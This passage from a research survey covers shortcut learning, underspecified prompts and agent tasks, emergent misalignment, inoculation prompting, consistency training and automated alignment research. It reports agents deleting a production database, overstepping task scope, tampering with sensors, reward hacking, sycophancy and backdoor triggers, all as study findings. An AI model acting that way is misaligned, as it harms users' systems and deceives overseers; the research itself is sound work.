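In the full method, each model trains further without the penalties on the parts of the image it relies on most. The researchers then train new models on the parts that the most accurate models used.

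The 85.4% result depends on someone picking the right model for each test, which the researchers did using the test labels. It also depends on the unlabelled images including the test collages, which let the algorithm learn that the four pictures vary separately.

On Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour images, Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained network. Accuracy on unseen hospital data rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 82.5% for the best model, again chosen with the test labels. On a second set of unseen hospital data, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 88.4%, but the best model was usually a different one. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model that worked best elsewhere will work best on its own images.

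It could choose with a modest number of its own labels. When the researchers held back 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set. An accuracy near 80% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is small compared with a gain of 14 points.

### Choosing with a handful of labels

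Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, need far fewer labels because they ask only about images on which the candidates disagree. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several heads, which are small classifiers that share the rest of the network. It works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled images from the place where the model will be used.
2. Train every head to predict the training labels, and at the same time train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images.
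3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the training data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. It is zero when one prediction gives no information about the other. The last term keeps the share of images that a head assigns to each class close to an expected share, so that no head labels every image a bird. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

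In DivDis, Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information between the heads' predictions instead of simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that reversed every answer of another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. Mutual information is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree, so DivDis penalises both.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests its method, DivDis, on a harder version of the Waterbirds dataset. It removes all the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training set, so that the background predicts the label perfectly, but keeps such birds in the unlabelled images. With two heads and 16 labels to choose between them, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them in the same way raised this only to 36.0%, because neither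 network was good.

On this dataset and a similar version of CelebA, DivDis with four labels also beat two methods that trained on 128 labelled examples. One added the examples to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer.

A simple calculation shows why so few labels can be enough. In a task with two classes, when two heads disagree about an image, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the better head is right about 85% of the images they disagree on. One label then identifies the better head 85% of the time, five labels 97% of the time, and fifteen labels 99.9% of the time. In another experiment, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and one label was enough to find the best head.

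In that experiment, a person could have chosen between the heads without a new label. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Someone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could have picked the right head from the heat maps for a single training picture.

On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. Other researchers got about the same accuracy, 90.5%, by varying the colour of the stain, as described earlier. An engineer who knows that hospitals stain their slides differently may therefore not need images from a new hospital. DivDis did worse on the ordinary version of CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%.

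### What the unlabelled data must contain

DivDis and similar methods need unlabelled images in which the features predict different labels. If every bird in the new photographs is among trees, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background will make the same predictions. How often the features conflict also matters.

DivDis works best when the features are independent in the unlabelled images, which may explain its weak result on CelebA. About 15% of the people in the CelebA training set are blond and 42% are men, so 6% of the images would show blond men if hair colour and gender were independent, but only 1% do. If the unlabelled images have similar proportions, a head that correctly recognises hair colour and one that correctly recognises gender would not give independent answers.

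Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Suppose half of 1,000 unlabelled photographs show birds, half have trees in the background, and the object and background clash in 100 of them. If two heads each call half the photographs "bird" and their predictions are independent, they disagree on 500. So on at least 400 photographs, one of the heads must be wrong about the feature it is supposed to follow.

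In their method, ACE, the engineer instead specifies the smallest share of unlabelled images in which the features could plausibly clash. If that share is 10%, the algorithm finds the 10% of images on which the two heads are already most likely to disagree and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those images. The table compares what four methods need from the unlabelled data. D-BAT, which dates from about the same time as DivDis, trains models to disagree as much as possible.

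| Method | Use of the unlabelled data | What the data must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues | To learn how real pictures vary | Ideally, they include the kinds of variation expected in use |
| DivDis | To make the heads' answers independent | The features are independent of each other |
| D-BAT | To make the models disagree on every image | The features clash in every image |
| ACE | To make the heads disagree on a chosen share of images | The features clash at least that often |

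Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets in which two features matched perfectly during training. They varied how often the features clashed in the unlabelled data, from 10% to 100%. DivDis got its best results when the features clashed half the time, and D-BAT when they always clashed. With its minimum clash rate set to 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With the minimum set to 50%, it beat them when the true rate was 50% or more but did poorly below that.

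On the ordinary Waterbirds dataset, ACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with a minimum of 50%, but only 53.9% with a minimum of 10%. DivDis reached 67.7% and ordinary training 51.1%. ACE's lead over DivDis, 3.2 points at best, is not convincing because the DivDis runs had a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% for DivDis on this dataset, so details of the setup seem to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

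An engineer who can't guess the minimum could raise it step by step until the validation loss gets worse, which happens when the heads are forced to disagree about images in which the features match. This method gave a very clear signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic ones. However, Daniels and colleagues used their knowledge of the true shares to choose the cut-off for "worse".

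Knowledge of the task can sometimes replace the final labels. Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes its sensors report a success that did not happen. One head may learn to predict whether the sensors report success, and the other whether the system really succeeded. In these datasets, the system never tampers when the outcome is good. So when the heads disagree, the intended head must be the one that predicts "no success", and nobody has to label an example. ACE came close to the best existing method on one of two datasets but did not beat it on either.

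### Labelling groups instead of answers

To choose a head in DivDis, a person only has to say whether an unusual photograph shows a waterbird. Group labels also require someone to suspect that the model relies on the background, but an engineer can use them to correct an existing model.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinary training often learns the intended feature well but gives it too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every bird appeared on its usual background, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, the figure was 94%, almost as high as for a network trained on grey-background images.

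They therefore keep the network and replace only its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They train the new layer on a part of the validation set in which all groups are equally common. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as "female" or "Muslim".

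| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO with group labels for all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although it used group labels only for the validation set. Average accuracy fell on all four, by between 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 4.9 points on CivilComments.

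Just Train Twice uses group labels only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has these labels should also use them to find a better model.

A new last layer can only use features that the rest of the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures of a digit and a vehicle in which the digit always matched the label. They could not recover the vehicle feature well, because the digit is much easier to learn. They also tested pictures in which an object's shape suggests one class and its texture another. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

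An engineer can also label the groups of a small share of the training examples and train a model to predict the rest. *BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) does this, then uses the given and predicted labels to train a second model with Group DRO. The experiments used group labels for 1% to 33% of the training examples, plus an equal number of validation examples. On four image datasets, the method had higher worst-group accuracy than every tested method that uses no group labels, and it came close to Group DRO with every group label.

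Sohoni and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the worst-group loss can exceed the lowest possible value. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of group-labelled examples in the smallest group, so halving it takes four times as many of these examples. A random sample may contain very few examples from that group. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. If someone labels a random 1%, or 48 images, there is a 57% chance that the sample will include none of those 56. The same effort would be much more useful if the person looked for unusual images, or if an algorithm like DivDis found them.

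### Shortcuts written out as rules

People can also say in words what should not matter, for example that a comment isn't toxic just because it mentions a religion. *UNMASK* tries to automate this step for text classifiers by having a language model propose irrelevant patterns and write code to detect them. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.

A pattern can predict a label without affecting the classifier, so the researchers test whether the classifier uses it. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The detection code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning is the same. If the classifier becomes clearly less confident in the associated label, the researchers conclude that it was using the pattern.

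On MultiNLI, the program selected ten patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of one label by ten. The experiment can therefore keep an engineer from correcting a model for a shortcut it doesn't use.

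The same code then supplies group labels. HANS tests models on pairs of sentences that share many words, though one need not follow from the other. The best correction method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human group labels.

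The experiment shows whether a classifier uses a pattern, but not whether it should. In UNMASK, language models make this judgement twice, when one proposes a pattern as unnecessary for the task and when another decides whether an edit has kept the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. But one of the ten patterns selected for CivilComments was derogatory language, which most people would consider part of what makes a comment toxic. The patterns also covered only six of the dataset's eight identity groups, missing "male" and "female".

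Even a correct list of patterns can leave a decision to people. For one correction method, *UNMASK* compares its patterns with a list of single words that predict toxicity. Compared with the word list, its patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments that mentioned any of the eight groups, but less accurate on toxic ones. Whoever runs the website has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed attacks.

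Since the program describes each pattern in plain language, a person could read the ten descriptions in a few minutes and cross out "derogatory language". A missing pattern would be harder to notice. The program can't find shortcuts that are difficult to write as a rule, such as those based on a text's topic or style.

### Alternatives that nobody finds

A person who chooses from a language model's list of possible explanations for some data depends on the list being complete. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how complete such lists are, using puzzles with many correct answers, all of which a program can list. In one puzzle, the model is given which parts of a system change when someone disturbs each part, and it proposes diagrams of cause and effect that fit. In another, it is given a view of a stack of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional structures that match.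 In a third, it proposes logical formulas that fit observed traits of parents and offspring. Each model got as many attempts as there were correct answers. The table shows the share of the correct answers that three models from 2025 found.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect, 160 answers | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Block structures, 125 answers | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
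| Logical formulas, hardest version | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

On smaller versions of the first two puzzles, all three models found at least 95% of the answers. On the larger versions, every answer they gave was correct, but many were repeats. A program that drew correct answers at random, with repeats allowed, would find about 63% in the same number of attempts. The models therefore explored more than a tiny part of the possible answers in these two puzzles, but not systematically.

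The gaps in the third puzzle were less random. In one comparison of seven models, the best found 61% of the simple formulas, but none found any formula with more than three logical operators. When Chen and colleagues asked for formulas of each length separately, four models found some of the longer ones, but no more than 17%. Allowing more attempts or more randomness did not reliably help. Newer models may do better, and formal puzzles differ from shortcuts in photographs. But a bias towards simple answers would be a serious problem when the shortcut is simple and the intended rule is not.

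People must also be able to tell the alternatives apart. A heat map can separate a head that uses a digit from one that uses a vehicle, because the digit and the vehicle are in different parts of the picture, but it would not separate a head that uses a circle's colour from one that uses its shape. Teney and colleagues also trained three models to answer questions about pictures. The models relied on different visual clues but gave the same answers to most training and validation questions, and the researchers warn that people may not be able to understand what each model has learned.

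Labels have a similar limit, since they can only separate predictors that disagree about an available image. Daniels and colleagues add that two heads may disagree because of features unrelated to the task. Suppose one head recognises birds by the trees behind them and the other by the brightness of the sky. A person who labels the photographs on which they disagree will pick the better of two shortcuts, however many they label. Both heads could fail on birds in streets, and the person would find this out only by testing them on such photographs.

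## Do language models fill in what data and instructions leave open?

People rarely state everything they want. Someone who asks a travel agent to plan a week in China expects to hear about visas without asking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard such omissions as common in human language. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who left things out, for readers who mostly understood them anyway. It may therefore already have the kind of knowledge that a set of bird photographs lacks, so its users may need to specify less. Pretraining seemed to help in this way with the edited film reviews, where BERT lost much less accuracy than a small network trained from scratch.

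Language models should be best at filling in what data and instructions leave open when most people want the same thing. Most readers of a long answer like a summary at the top, and a model can learn this from other people's texts. But if a programmer has three old branches of code and tells a model to delete "the old one", the model can't learn from other people's texts which branch the programmer means, so it has to look for clues or ask.

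### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products). A language model proposed candidates, partly from developers' existing prompts, and human annotators picked the ones they found important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

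Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of answers that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points across GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as putting a summary first (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). The models would have met 65.2% of the requirements in existing prompts without being told, so developers don't seem to know which ones they can leave out.

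Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on what else was in the prompt, and performance varied between prompts more than twice as much as it did for stated requirements. Default behaviour can change when developers switch to a newer version of a model. In comparisons between versions, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim, which a developer who tested only the stated requirements would not have noticed.

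Stating every requirement in the prompt didn't solve the problem. The models followed 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o followed 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow long lists of requirements more reliably.

Yang and colleagues also automated the choice of which requirements to state in the prompt. Their search tries different subsets and keeps the prompt whose answers meet the most requirements, stated or not. It improved Llama's results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But it needs the full list of requirements and a reliable check for each, so a person still has to decide what the answers should be like.

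### Long tasks with missing details

Missing details matter more when a model works as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions. A deleted piece could be part of the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a budget), an input (which file to use) or the context (who "the team" is).

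They ran agents several times on each shortened task. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed, harmless if the agents reliably succeeded, and mixed otherwise. They selected 50 critical, 20 harmless and 30 mixed cases from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many different software tools. The drops in the table reflect this selection, so they don't show how often ordinary instructions cause failures. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the last two columns, the agent could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted details.

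| Model | Full instructions | Shortened | Shortened, can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 regained more than half of its lost score by asking questions, but GPT-5.2 stayed well below its original score even though it asked almost every time. A language model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something.

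The agents guessed some kinds of information much better than others. Without asking questions, Opus 4.5 solved 91.7% of the tasks with missing context, though apparently there were only about a dozen of these, and only 36.7% of those with a missing constraint. A constraint such as a budget or a cut-off date is usually one person's decision, so general knowledge helps little in guessing it.

An agent's environment can sometimes supply details that its instructions leave out. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software, Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the shortened tasks and rarely asked questions, probably because the code contained many of the missing details. But GPT-5.2's success rate on the same tasks rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions.

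Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when given phrases like "the file", whereas deleting the detail entirely could make them notice that something was missing.

Users can also influence how often an agent asks. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts instead of 186. The gain from asking, measured with partial credit, shrank from 23.3 to 16.7 points. How many errors a user should accept to avoid an interruption depends on the user and the task, and the agent can't work this out from the instructions alone unless someone has told it.

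### Agents that guess the target

A wrong guess can do lasting damage when an agent works on live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. The paper's benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Each task has one correct action, such as deleting a particular stale branch, and a program checks exactly what the agent changed.

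Each instruction has 32 versions, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Everything else stays the same, so differences in behaviour must come from the wording or from chance. The table shows the results for five combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. An agent oversteps when it changes the wrong thing or does more than the task requires.

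| Agent software and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped after an analysis or a plan. When the agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks correctly, which would rank it first on a benchmark that only counted completed tasks, but it also overstepped most often because it nearly always acted.

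How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. With the vaguest wording, which fitted several objects, 8.6% were fully correct, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1%. Unclear wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

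Agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, even when the target was unique. Some of those instructions were unclear about the action. Staying within scope is also harder on some tasks, because changing a shared setting affects other parts of the system. Agents exceeded the scope in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, but in 14.4% on tasks such as managing a list of reported problems.

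These rates come from agents that could act without a person's approval, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. A real workplace may also contain clues that the simulated one lacked. But how often the agents asked varied widely, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

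### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from much broader data than a bird classifier does. This might protect them from shortcuts, because trees are a less reliable cue when the training pictures show birds in many places. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the shortcuts that remain.

The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a spurious feature could explain. For instance, a model may answer "rainy" for a sunny scene because a person in it has an umbrella. For each question, an image generator then made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the feature.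 This left 124 different spurious correlations.

On the original pictures, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers had selected pictures that mislead GPT-4o, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated pictures with the spurious feature, the reasoning model o3 scored 50.0%, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the newest models make such mistakes.

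A general warning helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy only to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained two small models on some of the spurious correlations and tested them on others. The table shows their accuracy on the original pictures for the unseen correlations, and on ordinary questions.

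| Training data | Llama 3.2 11B, misleading | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Both kinds | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

So training against some shortcuts can help with shortcuts that nobody showed the model, although each test used only about 25 of the original pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

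Another possible explanation is that the model simply learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is always wrong in the misleading pictures. This would help on unseen misleading pictures and hurt on ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the table. Adding ordinary questions to the training data makes that rule less useful, and doing so recovered about half of the loss on ordinary questions.

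### Narrow examples with broad effects

Post-training examples can also be underspecified. This may explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues (2025) found in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious". A model would answer coding requests the same way whichever lesson it learned, but its answers to almost everything else would differ.

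Harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on answers with popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model treats the unusual answers as a sign of malicious intent and moves away from its usual helpful character.

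*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that changing the learning schedule had little effect on the outcome, but that the model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The model's earlier training seems to give it an inductive bias towards the broad lesson, which would explain why repeating the fine-tuning rarely produces the narrow one.

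Betley and colleagues found less misalignment when the insecure code in the training examples appeared in an educational context, which provides a harmless explanation for the code.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method. They add a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to the training examples, asking for the trait they don't want the model to learn. After training, they remove the prompt.

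The simplest experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. When the training examples began with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

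The training answers were the same in all three cases, so one sentence determined which habit the model learned. Language and capitals always occurred together, like colour and shape in the red circles and blue squares. In that example, the engineer separated colour from shape by recolouring the pictures. With inoculation prompting, the engineer leaves the answers unchanged and adds an instruction that accounts for one of the features.

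A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability p and in English with probability 1 − p, and the loss on a Spanish training answer is −ln p. Each example pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.99, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still has to learn them from training.

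Experiments broadly support this explanation. For example, Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though there was no reason to expect this before the training. The effect was weaker in a similar test with an assistant called Alice, who used capitals.

Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, and substantially reduced it for examples of cheating on tests and for the unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code, so it was possible to learn the behaviour without the broad misalignment. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded one without that detail did not.

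People don't always have to describe the unwanted behaviour exactly. In another experiment, half of the training examples contained insecure code and a secret trigger phrase, which taught the model to misbehave whenever it saw the phrase. An instruction that mentioned malicious behaviour after "an unusual token" largely prevented this without naming the phrase. Instructions that mentioned no trigger were much less effective. The engineer therefore has to suspect what kind of problem the data contain, but doesn't have to find the bad examples.

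Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same method in four settings in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they tried to stop a model from learning to cheat on programming tests by asking in the training prompts for code that works only on the given tests. The method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the desired skills. It worked better with prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour strongly before training, so engineers can compare prompts without training a model on each.

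This test can also show that a prompt is unsuitable. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the original model refuses harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings to find a stronger prompt, which asked the model to play a villainous advisor. Small changes in wording also matter. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than those mentioning only evil.

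A more serious limit is that the unwanted behaviour may be hidden rather than removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including harmless ones. Tan and colleagues had seen similar results and suggested that the model may learn to show the trait only in certain contexts. A developer who tested the model only with its usual system prompt could miss these answers, so the stress tests need to cover the prompts that users will write.

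### Consistency training

An inoculation prompt requires someone to describe the flaw. Consistency training needs less human input because the training signal comes from the model's own answers. It rewards a model for giving the same answer to different versions of a prompt, or for being consistent in some other way.

One version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), resembles data augmentation. An engineer pairs a plain question with a version that contains a misleading cue, such as the user's guess. The model answers the plain question, and training teaches it to give the same answer to the version with the cue. The engineer decides which change should not matter, as in ordinary augmentation, but the model supplies the label. If its answer to the plain question is bad, training teaches it to give that bad answer to the version with the cue as well. Activation consistency training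 (ACT) uses the same pairs but matches the model's internal activity across the two versions instead of its answers.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested these two methods and five others. In the other five, the model produces its own training answers, for example by generating several and keeping the one it is most confident in, or by revising a first draft. The researchers began by fine-tuning open models to have one of four flaws:

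- Reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.
- Emergent misalignment, which they caused with examples of risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.
- A shortcut in restaurant reviews, where the word "ambiance" stands in for positive sentiment.

The sycophancy data are underspecified. In about 20 training conversations, a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant confirmed it, which fits both "check the answer" and "agree with the user". In the test, users proposed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. The table shows how consistency training changed each flaw. The last two columns give the average change in each flaw's frequency, in percentage points.

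| Flaw | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| "Ambiance" shortcut | 50% of 173 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In Africa and Mani's experiments, consistency training usually made sycophancy worse. Irpan and colleagues (2025), who introduced ACT, had found that such training reduces sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models, which usually answer plain questions well. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic, so the answers the models learned to copy were often sycophantic too. The effect also depended on whether the starting model had been post-trained to follow instructions. With the five methods that generate training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the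 base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the post-trained version.

They think consistency training strengthens flaws that appear in the same form every time and weakens those that vary. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the models cheated in many different ways. But in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never decreased and rose by 23.0 points on average, perhaps because larger models cheat more consistently.

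Some of the benefit may not come from consistency. Training models on one of their own answers per question, without selecting or revising any, reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs. It also lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points, whereas having the model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. The steps meant to improve the answers therefore seem partly responsible for the increase in sycophancy.

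The shortcut in the restaurant reviews is the most similar to those in image classifiers. In the training data, positive reviews mentioned "ambiance" and negative ones didn't, and the test reviews reversed this. Consistency training weakened the shortcut in about half of the runs. Overall, it neither entrenched nor removed the shortcut, and the changes for ACT and BCT were not statistically significant.

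This is to be expected if agreement doesn't show which feature is intended. A model that relies on the word "ambiance" can be just as consistent as one that relies on the reviewer's opinion. Pairing each review with a copy that lacks the word would not necessarily help. A model that relies entirely on "ambiance" calls every review without it negative, so consistency training would teach it to call the original reviews negative too, including the enthusiastic ones.

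## Can AI agents design the training data and the tests?

Consistency training automates one step of the work, because the model supplies its own training answers. An AI agent can run the whole cycle of reading the literature, writing training data, training a model, checking the test scores and trying again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested these agents on ten known faults of language models. The agents reduced all ten, but people had chosen the faults and the tests that measured them.

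Earlier the same year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) used agents to look for ways in which weak models can supervise the training of stronger ones.

### How the agents worked

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving its users. Chen and colleagues built their agents on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the company Anthropic, and assigned five agents to each failure. The agents worked as follows:

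1. Four helper agents survey the published methods and write a shared summary.
2. Each research agent proposes a method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or answers from a stronger model.
4. The approved program trains a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

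The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, making between 44 and 221 attempts per failure. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents.

If a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap that a method closes on one benchmark is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

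A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares (the nth root of the product of n shares). A method therefore scores zero overall if it fails to improve the score on even one benchmark.

| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
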